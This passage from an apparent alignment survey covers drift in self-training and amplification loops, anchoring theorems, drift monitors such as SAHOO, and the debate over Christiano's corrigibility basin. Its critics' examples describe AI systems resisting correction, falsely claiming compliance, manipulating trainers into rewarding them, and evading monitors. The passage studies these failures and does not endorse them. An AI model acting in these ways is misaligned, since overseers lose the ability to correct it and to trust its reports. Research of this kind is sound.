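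Developers can also use outcomes to choose a method of oversight, then apply that method where no outcomes exist. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the strong model trained without correct labels, which the researchers used only to score the methods of supervision. Anthropic hopes a method that works across many such tasks could be used to train agents to judge work that is harder to measure, such as how well someone has planned a research project. The weak point is that a method may not transfer from measurable tasks to others. The best method recovered only half as much of the gap on programming as on mathematics, and the researchers could detect that difference because they had correct answers.

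## Keeping the loop tied to human data

Small, uncorrected errors can still add up over many rounds, even when each question has a well-chosen source of correction. Developers can limit the total error by reusing an anchor, a fixed element such as a set of human answers or the original model, in every round.

### Drift with and without an anchor

Suppose that every round moves a system one unit away from where it started. After 100 rounds it is 100 units away, and the distance keeps growing. Now suppose that each round ends by pulling the system 10% of the way back to a fixed reference. If $d_n$ is the distance after $n$ rounds, then

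$$d_{n+1} = 0.9\,(d_n + 1).$$

The distance levels off at nine units, because a system at nine units moves to ten and is then pulled back by one. Starting from zero, the distance reaches 5.9 units after ten rounds and 7.9 after twenty. With a pull of $a$, the limit is $(1-a)/a$, which is 4 units for a 20% pull and 99 units for a 1% pull.

The same pull also limits real improvement. If each round also adds five units of real skill, 100 rounds without an anchor produce 500 units of skill and 100 of drift. With the 10% pull, they produce about 45 and 9. The ratio is the same, so the anchor helps only if a large drift does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Developers could recover the lost skill by moving the anchor to a recent model, but the new anchor would include that model's drift. If they did this every 20 rounds, the system would drift another 7.9 units each time.

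Drift is harder to contain when it feeds on itself. If each round multiplies the existing drift by $g$ before adding a new unit, then

$$d_{n+1} = (1-a)(g\,d_n + 1),$$

which levels off only if $(1-a)g$ is below 1. A 10% pull can contain drift that grows by 5% per round, at about 16 units, but not drift that grows by 20%.

Restarting from the original model limited drift in several of the experiments described earlier. This anchors the model's parameters. Developers can also anchor the training data by keeping some of it fixed, and for one kind of loop there is a theorem about how much fixed data is needed.

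### The reference-mixing theorem

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, studied models that retrain on their own outputs after people have selected the ones they like. In each round, the model produces $K$ outputs and a person picks one, usually but not always the one with the highest reward. The next model trains on a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ comes from a fixed reference distribution and the rest consists of the chosen outputs. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ in round $t$, then

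$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x).$$

The factor $H_t(x)$ shows how much selection raises or lowers the frequency of $x$. It can never exceed $K$.

The main result depends on the idea of a contraction. An update $T$ is a contraction if it always brings two different models closer together by at least some fixed factor $\rho < 1$:

$$d(Tp, Tq) \le \rho\, d(p, q).$$

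Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outputs. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every starting model converges to it geometrically, with at most $\rho^n$ of the original distance remaining after $n$ rounds.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the update is a contraction with $\rho = K(1-\alpha)$ whenever this is below 1. The factor $K$ appears because the person sees $K$ outputs, and a difference between two models could show up in any of them. Mixing in reference data then shrinks the difference by $1-\alpha$. The condition is the same as in the toy calculation, with $K$ as the growth factor, and it requires

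$$\alpha > \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The share of reference data must exceed 50% if people choose between two outputs, 75% if among four, and 90% if among ten. With two outputs and 60% reference data, $\rho$ is 0.8, so at most 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

The analysis covers four regimes. An infinite pool is a mathematical idealisation of people choosing from a very large number of outputs.

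| Outputs shown | No reference data | With reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number $K$ | Converges, but the limit is unstable | Unique, stable limit and geometric convergence if $\alpha > (K-1)/K$ |
| Infinite pool | Converges, but the limit is unstable | Converges to a stable limit with an explicit formula, under milder conditions on $\alpha$ |

Without reference data, the model ends up producing only the outputs that people like best on average. This outcome is unstable because a tiny change in reward can change which outputs those are. Suppose a rail plan has a reward of 1.00 and a bus plan 0.99. The loop eventually proposes only rail, but an error that lowers rail's reward by 0.02 would make it settle on buses instead. With pairs and 60% reference data, the theorem limits the effect of a reward error of that size to two percentage points, however many rounds follow.

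The instability may take many rounds to matter. With a very large pool, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of rail by about 1.01 per round, so it would take about 460 rounds to turn even odds into 99 to 1, compared with five rounds for a lead of one full point.

The stability also limits how far the model can improve. At least a share $\alpha$ of every new model's outputs follows the reference distribution, so a model that meets the condition for pairs always moves less than half of its probability away from the reference. Suppose there are two answers, equally common in the reference data, and people who see both pick the better one 73% of the time. With 60% reference data, the better answer settles at 58% of outputs. With 10%, it settles at 89%, and with none, it reaches 100%.

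In this two-answer case, any positive share of reference data gives a single limit, so the theorem's threshold is sufficient but not always necessary. Zhao and colleagues leave open what generally happens below it. In the infinite-pool case, any positive share can be enough if the reference distribution gives the best outputs nonzero probability. This suggests that the threshold for finite pools may be stricter than necessary.

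### How far the theorem applies to amplification

The theorem assumes that each new model matches its training mixture exactly, which rules out the copying errors of real distillation. It also assumes that rewards stay fixed, so people may disagree or choose inconsistently, but the overall pattern of their preferences cannot depend on the model. In iterated amplification, $H$ judges with help from $X$, so $H$'s standard can change as $X$ changes.

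Selection also differs from amplification in that it changes how often the model gives answers it can already produce, whereas $H$ combines several subanswers into an answer that may be beyond any single copy of $X$. If the same counting argument applied, an $H$ who asks five subquestions would need a reference share above 80%. Developers do not have a supply of reliable reference answers for tasks beyond human scale. They could use answers from unaided people, but these would pull the system back towards human limitations.

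A unique limit is not necessarily a good one, because it depends on the reference data, the share $\alpha$ and the preferences of the people who choose. Zhao and colleagues use "superalignment" for a loop whose reward rises steadily and whose path changes little under small reward errors. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it does not cover a reward that is badly wrong from the start.

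In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) relaxed the assumption of fixed preferences by letting users' tastes move slightly towards the generative model's average output after every round. Without reference data, any single output can become the end state, and one with a large enough early advantage takes over both the model and the users' preferences. With enough reference data, the model and the preferences converge to a single joint limit from any starting point.

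Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, the model moved towards cats. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds of image stayed about equally common in both cases.

These experiments fall well outside the theorem's guarantee. At the strength of preference they used, its condition holds only if fewer than one training example in ten billion comes from the model, but in the anchored runs one in ten did. The simulated preferences also changed by only 1% per round, so the initial preference still had 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. The images stayed balanced because most of the training data was balanced, but the two groups of users still wanted different things.

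Developers can also choose reference data to protect what the loop tends to lose. Wei and colleagues required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images. An evenly balanced reference set failed even when it supplied half of the training data, while a set weighted towards those four classes succeeded with only a third. The weighted set cost slightly more because examples of those classes were more expensive.

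A training loop can avoid collapse without reference data, although Zhao and colleagues call such data essential for stability. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop in which two groups with different tastes take turns at random to select the training data. If the groups' favourites are distinct enough, the model keeps producing both without reference data. For example, if one group makes 60% of the selections and each group favours the other's preferred outputs at most a tenth as strongly as its own, the first group's favourites end up as 56% to 67% of the outputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, outputs that neither group favours still disappear.

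The two groups have fixed tastes and make fixed shares of the selections, which helps keep this loop from drifting. A similar arrangement in amplification would need judges whose views the system does not shape.

### Feedback that the system can reinterpret but not ignore

Mixing in human data leaves open how a system will interpret it. Demski argues in *Learning Normativity* that a system should be able to work out what people meant, because feedback can be mistaken or ambiguous. Someone who says "I don't understand this" may mean "I don't approve of this". If people label foods as fruits or vegetables and the system later decides that the distinction is not useful, it should keep the information in the labels but need not keep the categories.

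*Recursive Quantilizers II* turns this into two aims. Robust listening requires that the system never reach a state where it entirely ignores people, so that they can correct it if it goes wrong. Arbitrary reinterpretation allows the system to completely change how it interprets their feedback. The aims conflict because a system with enough freedom to reinterpret feedback can explain away any objection. If a planner complains that a transit design neglects people without cars, the system might decide that the planner was tired, or was really objecting to the price.

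Demski tries to meet both aims by combining the literal first round with the more careful later ones. This works as intended only if all the feedback is available at the start, but in practice people discover many problems by watching partly trained systems. Demski pictures the process as a graph of amplification against human input. Amplifying a system with very little human input probably produces nonsense. With a moderate amount, the system may find the right track, but may also become highly capable and malign. With enough input, it falls into a basin of attraction where further amplification gives good results.

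A sensible path through this graph keeps amplification low at first and adds a lot of human input before each increase. More feedback moves the system to the right only while the system still interprets feedback reasonably. Demski notes that it is hard to know when amplification has gone too far for the system to do so.

The proposed safeguard is to restart training from scratch with all the feedback collected so far:

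1. The original, literal rule scores candidate systems against the whole pool of feedback, which produces the first distribution of systems.
2. Those systems reread the whole pool with a slightly better understanding and select the next distribution. This repeats until the process settles, or until developers are no longer confident that it has stayed on course.
3. People work with the result and add new feedback to the pool, and training begins again at the first step.

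Demski accepts that restarting after every batch of feedback would be impractical, since 50 batches with 20 rounds after each restart would require 1,000 rounds. A less demanding alternative might be to train the system to seek the result it would have reached if it had known everything from the beginning. The system would have to learn this aim early, before it could reinterpret the instruction.

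Demski's later post *Complete Feedback* describes a broader version of listening, in which trainers can make any correction to any part of the system. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not allow this. A system may form the hypothesis that anything people reward is good, even when the system has manipulated them into rewarding it, and no reward can rule that hypothesis out. With complete feedback, trainers could reject the hypothesis directly. The system would accept all past feedback but would learn not to trust future feedback it could obtain through manipulation.

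A commenter on that post warned that continued training could undo or bypass such corrections if they make the system worse at its training objective. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety, since people still have to recognise harmful hypotheses in order to reject them.

### Shah and Demski on the order of feedback

Rohin Shah, whose newsletter summary questioned the need for learning at every level, also raised a dilemma in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Bad early feedback can lock in a bad outcome if the order of feedback matters, but if the order does not matter, the system cannot consistently improve its interpretation of feedback over time.

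Suppose a planner calls a transit design "weird" and later explains that this meant "unusual", not "bad". A system that learns from each comment as it arrives may already have inferred that unusual designs are bad and that anyone who defends them is mistaken, so it could dismiss the explanation. But if the system must treat the two comments the same way regardless of their order, it is hard to see how an early comment could help it interpret a later one.

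Demski replied that restarts avoid the choice. Every comment goes into the same pool, so the order of the comments has no effect. Interpretation can still improve between rounds within each run, because the system rereads the whole pool each round with the understanding it gained in the previous one. Demski claimed only that constant restarts show there is no fundamental trade-off, not that they were feasible.

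Shah was not convinced, and asked whether the first few pieces of feedback would still determine the first distribution, which might then lock in a bad way of interpreting everything else. Demski answered that this was true of the system in the original post but not of one that restarts, where all the feedback so far determines the first distribution. Shah still did not follow, suspected they had different versions of the proposal in mind, and thought finding the misunderstanding was unlikely to teach them anything new. Writing the procedure as pseudocode would have been the way to settle it. Demski replied "Fair", and this part of the discussion ended.

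Demski's answer resolves the dilemma as Shah first stated it, because the order of the comments is separate from the order of the rounds. Two related problems remain. First, every restart uses the same literal rule in its first round, so if that rule misreads the feedback badly enough, each run can lock in the same mistake. Second, although the order within the pool does not matter, its contents still depend on history. People comment on the behaviour they have seen, so they will not comment on a fault that an early system hides.

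### Measuring drift from the original model

Anchors and restarts limit drift but don't measure it. To measure it, developers should compare each new system with the original, because a comparison with the previous system can miss a slow change. If each round changes a system by 2% in the same direction and an alarm sounds at 5%, a comparison with the previous version will never trigger the alarm, but a comparison with the original will trigger it in the third round. Comparing with the original helps even more when measurements are noisy. If measurements vary by two units at random and the system drifts by half a unit per round, the noise hides one round of drift, but after 20 rounds the drift is ten units, well above the noise.

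Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *SAHOO* to monitor the language model Qwen3-8B as it repeatedly revised its own work. They gave the model 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that test truthfulness. After each answer, the system built a new prompt that described the answer's problems and asked the model to improve it, for up to 20 cycles. The system did not retrain the model.

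Their Goal Drift Index compares the latest answers with the original ones. It is a weighted sum of four measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of two answers, as represented by the model's internal activity | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The overall spread of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
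| Lexical | How often each word or part of a word appears | 0.12 |

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the alarm level (0.44) using a small set of examples in which people had marked substantial drift. They also checked answers against explicit rules, such as a ban on invented facts, and estimated the risk that the next cycle would undo earlier gains.

| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Rule violations |
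|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The table gives reason to doubt that the index tracks alignment closely. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence, but their average index was only slightly higher than that of the other tasks and well below the alarm level. The explicit rules showed the problem much more clearly than the index did.

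This is unsurprising because the index measures changes in text. Correcting a program may change much of its text, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning with very little change. A low score is also not reassuring if the original answers were bad, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured a safety property more directly in their self-distillation experiments. For their main benchmark, a separate language model classified each answer to an unsafe request as a refusal or as compliance, so a reworded refusal still counted as a refusal. This kind of test detects only the failures it covers, but it does not count a change of style as a change in safety.

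The SAHOO results also provide little evidence about whether the safeguards worked, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without them. They only suggest that it would probably have drifted more. Their convergence figures conflict, with 27.5% of tasks converging in one passage and 91.5% in another. The total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, so it cannot include runs that a stopping rule ended early.

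### Deciding when to stop

The rules themselves are still a useful illustration of how developers could limit a loop. In SAHOO, a run should stop if any of these conditions is met:

- Quality has changed by less than 0.01 in three consecutive cycles.
- The drift index or the estimated risk of losing earlier gains exceeds its alarm level.
- An answer breaks all of the explicit rules.
- The run reaches the maximum number of cycles.

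Sahoo and colleagues also compared the gain in quality with the amount of drift. The first cycles brought large gains for little drift, but by the second or third cycle the ratio of gain to drift had fallen and begun to level off. They therefore suggest stopping after about five to seven cycles. They measured quality on tasks with known answers. A transit design has no such answers, so developers would have to rely on the assisted overseer, whose judgement may have drifted too.

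Demski proposed a stricter rule for recursive quantilizers in a comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The process should continue only if the next system is better than all earlier ones, perhaps on several measures at once. This rule would often end the process early. If each round has a 60% chance of producing an improvement, the chance of ten in a row is 0.6%.

Demski also suggested that each new system might have to halve the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the first round carried a 1% risk, the total over any number of rounds would stay below 2%, whereas a constant 1% risk would add up to 18% over 20 rounds. But the earlier systems would make these estimates, and Demski warns that a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. Keeping each new system close to the last would not remove this danger, because a new system might answer almost every question as its predecessor did and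 differ only in preferring a successor with the opposite values.

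## Whether a system that has drifted can be brought back

Anchors, restarts and stopping rules act on a system from outside, so they depend on overseers noticing that something has gone wrong. In later rounds, much of what overseers know about the system comes from its earlier versions. Christiano has argued that the right kind of system would help by looking for its own errors and letting people correct them. He has called this argument an important part of the optimism behind amplification.

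### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people check whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. This is broader than obeying an off switch. The argument has four steps:

1. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors inherit the distortion and may add to it.
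2. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences.
3. It can want this without knowing those preferences exactly. Even a rough understanding of the overseer is enough to tell that the overseer would like the understanding to improve.
4. Agents with many different small errors therefore all help to reduce them, and a broad region of starting points leads back to acceptable behaviour.

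The basin of attraction is the region from which a system that has drifted tends to return. Christiano compares successive systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam, where any stumble means a fall.

Suppose a transit planning system gives slightly too little weight to people without cars. If it pursues its own values, it will defend that weighting when planners ask it to help train the next version. A corrigible system would tell the planners that the result depends on the weighting and that it is unsure what they want, and ask them.

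Christiano describes an agent that acts on what its overseer wants now, including the wish to be able to correct it. When someone presses the off button, the agent turns off because that is what the person wants. It doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict this, or to predict that people object to being misled. Such predictions should get easier as systems become more capable. Deference is more fragile in an agent that pursues the overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only as a means to them. If its idea of those goals is slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction.

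Training may not produce the more robust kind of agent by default. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals give a system a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. Hudson's remedy is to alter the goal so that the system pursues, one step at a time, the reward it predicts it would earn if it could prevent updates at no cost. Actually preventing them then gains it nothing. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that were given the goal in a prompt. A prompt is easier to control than a goal learned in training, so these tests are weak evidence about whether such a goal would survive many rounds of distillation.

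### Why a loop needs the basin more than a single run does

A loop adds errors in every round and passes them to the helpers that judge the next, whereas a single training run adds its errors once and developers can study the finished system before anyone relies on it. Suppose each round of a loop adds one unit of error, after which the system and its overseers together remove half of the total. The error then levels off at one unit, as it would with a fixed anchor. But this correction depends on the system's willingness to accept it, so it works only inside the basin. If that willingness disappears beyond ten units, a sudden error of five units fades within a few rounds, but after a sudden error of fifteen, the total grows by one unit every round. The system can then be brought back only if people outside the loop notice in time and intervene, for example by restarting from an earlier version.

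In amplification, the values of a team of copies can drift even when each copy is nearly right. Christiano argues that the team will keep trying to correct this drift unless it is large enough to disrupt the team's corrigibility. If he is right, developers could concentrate on discrete failures that push the system out of the basin of corrigibility, and worry less about slight changes. This would also help the proof by induction that Leike and colleagues hoped for, because the proof would only have to show that each round keeps the system corrigible enough, which is a looser requirement than exact agreement with human values.

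Christiano calls this picture a simplification and "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly take it out of the ravine, so designers have to build agents whose likely successors all stay inside. Like anything else a system learns, corrigibility can also fail on unusual inputs, and Christiano accepts that being corrigible does not protect a system against such failures.

### Whether human values need a basin too

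Wei Dai found the argument persuasive but later noticed a gap in it. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as one agent. This agent may have a distorted version of the values the overseer would hold after careful thought, and a corrigible AI would serve the overseer faithfully despite the distortion. Overseers may give too much weight to a current ideology, reward moral certainty, or prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe. They may also be careless with messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them.

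Dai argues that we can conclude the outcome is safe only if we assume a second basin, around human values themselves, so that people who start out wrong eventually correct themselves. But if that basin exists, an AI trained directly on human values could also start out slightly wrong and eventually correct itself, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility.

One commenter replied that the basin is probably thick in some directions and thin in others. People are more likely to be wrong about a specific moral question than about how to look for mistakes, and a process with good general principles can use them to correct its specific beliefs. This works only if each system aims at what people would conclude after more thought. If each one aims only at the previous system's best guess, the result is a random walk. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and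 estimated generously that three people were working full time on the philosophical questions involved.

Another commenter argued that mistaken values are an existential problem only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility addresses this directly by keeping the system open to change, while an AI that learns values might lock in its best guess. Dai answered that overseers who dislike hearing counterarguments could also lock in their mistakes with a corrigible AI. Dai added that people could at least inspect what a value-learning system had concluded about how they form their opinions, and might be alarmed enough to act.

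Dai's objection applies even if a corrigible system stays correctable. The system would be corrected towards whatever its overseers want, and what they want may change during the process. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, simulated users' preferences shifted towards the model's own output. If real overseers change in the same way, they could fully approve every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

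### Errors that protect themselves

Other critics doubt that the basin of attraction around corrigibility extends in every direction. A large model can change in an enormous number of ways as it learns, and the argument requires a pull back towards corrigibility in each of them. If there were 200 independent kinds of error and each had a 99% chance of correcting itself, the chance of all 200 being corrected would be only about 13%.

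Defenders answer that the kinds of error are not independent. A proof that one plus one is two also rules out every other number, and ruling out more numbers does not make the proof less certain. Similarly, a single argument could cover many kinds of error, because an intelligent system that wants people to be able to correct it will not choose changes that prevent correction. Real updates also move a model in relatively few directions, so most conceivable errors may never come up.

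One defender compares the basin to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe receives and accepts new programs, engineers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language it accepts. If they install an awkward language by mistake, they can use it to install a better one. Similarly, if an AI obeys only polite requests, someone can politely ask it to obey all requests. But the engineers cannot repair a fault that stops the probe from accepting new programs. If they upload a program that does not run, for example, the probe will not respond to any later signal.

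Critics worry most about errors of that last kind. Suppose a corrigible assistant learns how deeply its supervisor cares about a close friend. It gradually comes to care about the friend too, considers what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt them, and resolves to help the supervisor with everything except that. The exception will probably never apply, so the assistant behaves exactly as before in more than 99.9% of situations. But if the supervisor asks it to give up the exception, it has a reason to refuse, or to claim falsely that it has complied.

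Defenders reply that a system that lies about accepting a change has already left the basin, so the example does not show that the basin is unstable inside. They also see the new loyalty as a failure to keep a goal stable, a problem that threatens any goal and that more intelligent systems should be better at avoiding. The critic answers that a system might become dangerous before it learns to prevent such failures, because it cannot know what it will conclude from a thought before having it, and once its goals have shifted it no longer wants the old ones back.

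The dispute mixes two claims, that a fully corrigible system stays corrigible and that a partly corrigible system helps people make it fully corrigible. The second claim holds for a system that is "95% corrigible" because it misunderstands some of what people want, since it will accept correction once they explain. It doesn't hold for a system that understands what people want but puts one commitment above correction.

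Training cannot simply restore corrigibility to a system that has drifted. Gradient descent reliably improves whatever the training score measures, but nobody has a score that measures corrigibility. A deceptive system could earn the same score as a corrigible one by taking the same actions for different reasons.

### When the visible faults run out

Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that it would not be enough for the system to want to help its developers find its faults. Developers improve a system by noticing a problem, working out its cause and designing a fix. Gillen expects them to resolve all the detectable problems quickly, after which the process runs "out of fuel" with the main problems still there.

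Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake for testing. The builder can easily find and fix leaks and drag on the lake. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test produces those stresses, so the builder has to predict them from theory and strengthen the ship in advance. An AI system faces the equivalent of the storm after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

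Some faults might not affect a system's behaviour during testing and would appear only later. The system might have a desire that it never considers until it has the means to fulfil it. It might follow a habit that looks like obedience, then drop it once it examines its own reasons. It might defer to an imagined overseer only where it thinks the overseer knows more, and so stop deferring as it learns.

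Progress on tests could mislead developers about how far a system has recovered. Suppose a system has 100 faults, 80 of which show up in tests, and each round of work removes half of the remaining visible ones. After ten rounds, the number of visible faults has fallen by 99.9% but the total by only 80%, so the system would look almost perfect to developers while 20 hidden faults remained. Training against bad behaviour can make this worse, because it may remove the behaviour and leave the cause.

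Something like this gap has already appeared on a small scale. The self-distilled models described earlier lost most of their safety training while their scores in mathematics and following instructions held up. But a safety test detected that loss, and Gillen is concerned about faults that no available test detects.

One reader asked why a system could not report a problem as soon as it began to encounter it. Gillen accepted that this could happen when a change is gradual, such as a system's growing sense that it knows more than its overseer. But in most of Gillen's examples, the system would change its mind as soon as it considered the question. The reader pointed out that people who lose their religion often have doubts long before they leave it. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy, with the developers as a pastor who tries to catch the doubts, and agreed that the pastor sometimes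 succeeds.

The other reply was that a more capable system could do more of the correcting itself, so progress would not stop at the limit of unaided human ability. Gillen answered that the dangerous flaws are the ones a system still endorses after thinking about them, and so would not repair.

Gillen concludes that building advanced AI in this way is "near guaranteed to fail", which is a much stronger claim than the ship analogy can support. Gillen reaches it by imagining possible designs of a mind and counting the ways each could pass every test and still go wrong, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. There is good support for the narrower claim that a shrinking list of known faults is poor evidence about faults that tests cannot detect. Christiano's argument does not contradict this, because it excludes such failures on unfamiliar inputs.

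Max Harms, whose research Gillen discusses, has moved some way towards this view. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, whereas Christiano expected corrigibility to come from training on people's immediate preferences. Harms argued that corrigibility is almost unique among useful goals because it does not lead an AI to protect that goal from change. On this argument, an almost-corrigible system should help its creators make it more corrigible, and slow, careful training could lead to safe superintelligence.

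Harms later kept the goal but became somewhat less optimistic about reaching it, arguing that the word "basin" relies on an artificial idea of distance. An almost corrigible system and a fully corrigible one may behave similarly but work very differently. Getting from the first to the second might require a different architecture, and such a large change could easily take the system out of the basin. Harms also came to expect that, without a much better theory of how minds work, the signs of a problem would disappear long before the problem did. When an engine stops making a worrying noise, a mechanic can test the repair by driving the car, but if a very powerful AI failed such a test, the results could be irreversible.

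The revision also reports an error in Harms's mathematics. Harms had defined a person's power as the difference between two expected outcomes, and proposed that the AI should maximise it. An AI could increase that difference by making the second outcome worse, so its best strategy was to ruin the world whenever people acted on their real values, which they normally do. No researcher who read the original proposal seems to have noticed. A system that pursued this goal perfectly would not have drifted, so checking for drift would not have caught the mistake.

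### How risk adds up over rounds

If corrigibility reduces drift to occasional jumps out of the basin, safety over a long loop depends on how likely a jump is in each round. The earlier limit for one round of Demski's quantilizers, $c/q$, is easy to derive.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a safe distribution $S$. An option $x$ outside that fraction has no chance of selection. An option inside it becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, because the same total probability is now spread over a smaller set. In both cases $Q(x) \le S(x)/q$, where $Q(x)$ is the chance that the quantilizer picks $x$. Let $K$ be the set of catastrophic options, and suppose their total probability under $S$ is $c$. Then

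$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{x \in K} Q(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x \in K} S(x) = \frac{c}{q}.$$

With $c$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 10%, as in the earlier example, the limit is 1%. This limit holds even if the value function $V$ is badly wrong, because the derivation does not depend on how $V$ ranks the options. The limit does depend on $c$, however. If one option in 1,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer takes only the top 0.1%, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing.

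Over many rounds, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round. If the risk in round $k$ is $r_k$, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, then

$$P(\text{no catastrophe in } n \text{ rounds}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-r_k) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k.$$

With a constant risk of 1%, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, as Demski suggested, the total never exceeds 2%, even if the loop runs forever. A steady decline is not always enough:

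| Risk in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% divided by the number of the round | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1%, halving each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the middle row, the risk keeps falling, but the total still approaches 100%, though extremely slowly. The total stays below 100% forever only if the individual risks have a finite sum. The value $c/q$ is only an upper limit, so a constant limit of 1% means that the guarantee gets weaker with every round, not that catastrophe will follow.

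A formal guarantee of corrigibility has the same difficulty in a more severe form. The agent in Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts deference to people first, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last of all, its task. Any agents it creates inherit the same order. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation over $T$ rounds is at most

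$$\varepsilon\,C\,\bigl(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\bigr).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures errors in learning and planning, $C$ depends on how firmly the agent puts safety above its task, and $\gamma$ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one.

The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the sum of all the weights in the agent's goal, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. The smallest margin is less than the smallest safety weight, and $B$ is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. The sum in brackets then grows more than ninefold with each round and passes 7,000 by the fifth. The proof shows that obedience can take priority over an ordinary task reward, but its multi-round guarantee soon becomes empty unless the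 errors are tiny.

### What would have to improve in each round

For the halving series, the limit $c/q$ has to halve in every round. Developers could raise $q$, which means optimising less. Raising it from 10% can lower the limit by a factor of ten at most, because at 100% the quantilizer is picking at random from $S$. Any further reduction requires a safer $S$. If $q$ stays at 10%, the share of catastrophic options in $S$ must fall from one in 1,000 in the first round to one in 512,000 in the tenth.

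Demski describes in *Recursive Quantilizers II* how this might happen. Each round would be overwhelmingly likely to produce better value functions and safer distributions for the next. The systems would also get better at recognising catastrophes, so later rounds could avoid dangers that earlier rounds could only hedge against by optimising gently. Demski did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

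Errors may also compound across rounds. A poor value function, picked by chance, can select a bad system, which then supplies the value function or safe distribution for another selection. Nothing in quantilization corrects this, so the process has to start inside the basin and each round has to improve on the last. Demski also suspects that $c$ may be larger than $q$ from the start. Suppose one system in a million has the intended values, and nine in a million have equally coherent but catastrophic values. A quantilizer that searches hard enough to single out the intended system needs a $q$ of about one in a million. The upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, $c/q$, is then nine, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed one.

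The ability to recognise danger really does have to keep growing, as Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, helps to show. Scrivens studies a gate that classifies each proposed update as safe or unsafe. If the two kinds of update overlap in the features that the gate examines, accepting fewer bad updates also means accepting fewer good ones. When the features follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate accepts a share

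$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + 1\bigr)$$

of the safe updates, where $\delta$ is the share of unsafe ones it accepts and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\delta$ at 1%, it accepts about 9% of the safe updates. If $\delta$ halves each round, it accepts only about 0.1% of them by the tenth. With one safe proposal per round, this gate would accept about a quarter of an update, on average, in its entire life. The loop would be safe because it had practically stopped. To go on accepting 9% in the tenth round, the gate would need bell curves about 2.8 standard deviations apart.

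These figures assume that proposals are equally hard to judge in every round. Proposals could become safer or easier to tell apart, as in Demski's hopeful account, or harder to judge as the systems become more capable than their overseers.

Scrivens proposes to avoid the trade-off by accepting only updates that come with a proof of safety. If a system has a safety margin $m$, and changing its parameters by one unit can use up at most $L$ of that margin, then every update smaller than $m/L$ is safe. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, and all 50 updates within the calculated distance passed. But the test counted an update as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, and $L$ was an estimate. Nobody can yet calculate a margin for whether a system still serves its overseers' intentions. Staying within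 a fixed distance of one system also limits how much it can improve, however many updates are accepted. To go further, developers would need a new proof for a new starting point.

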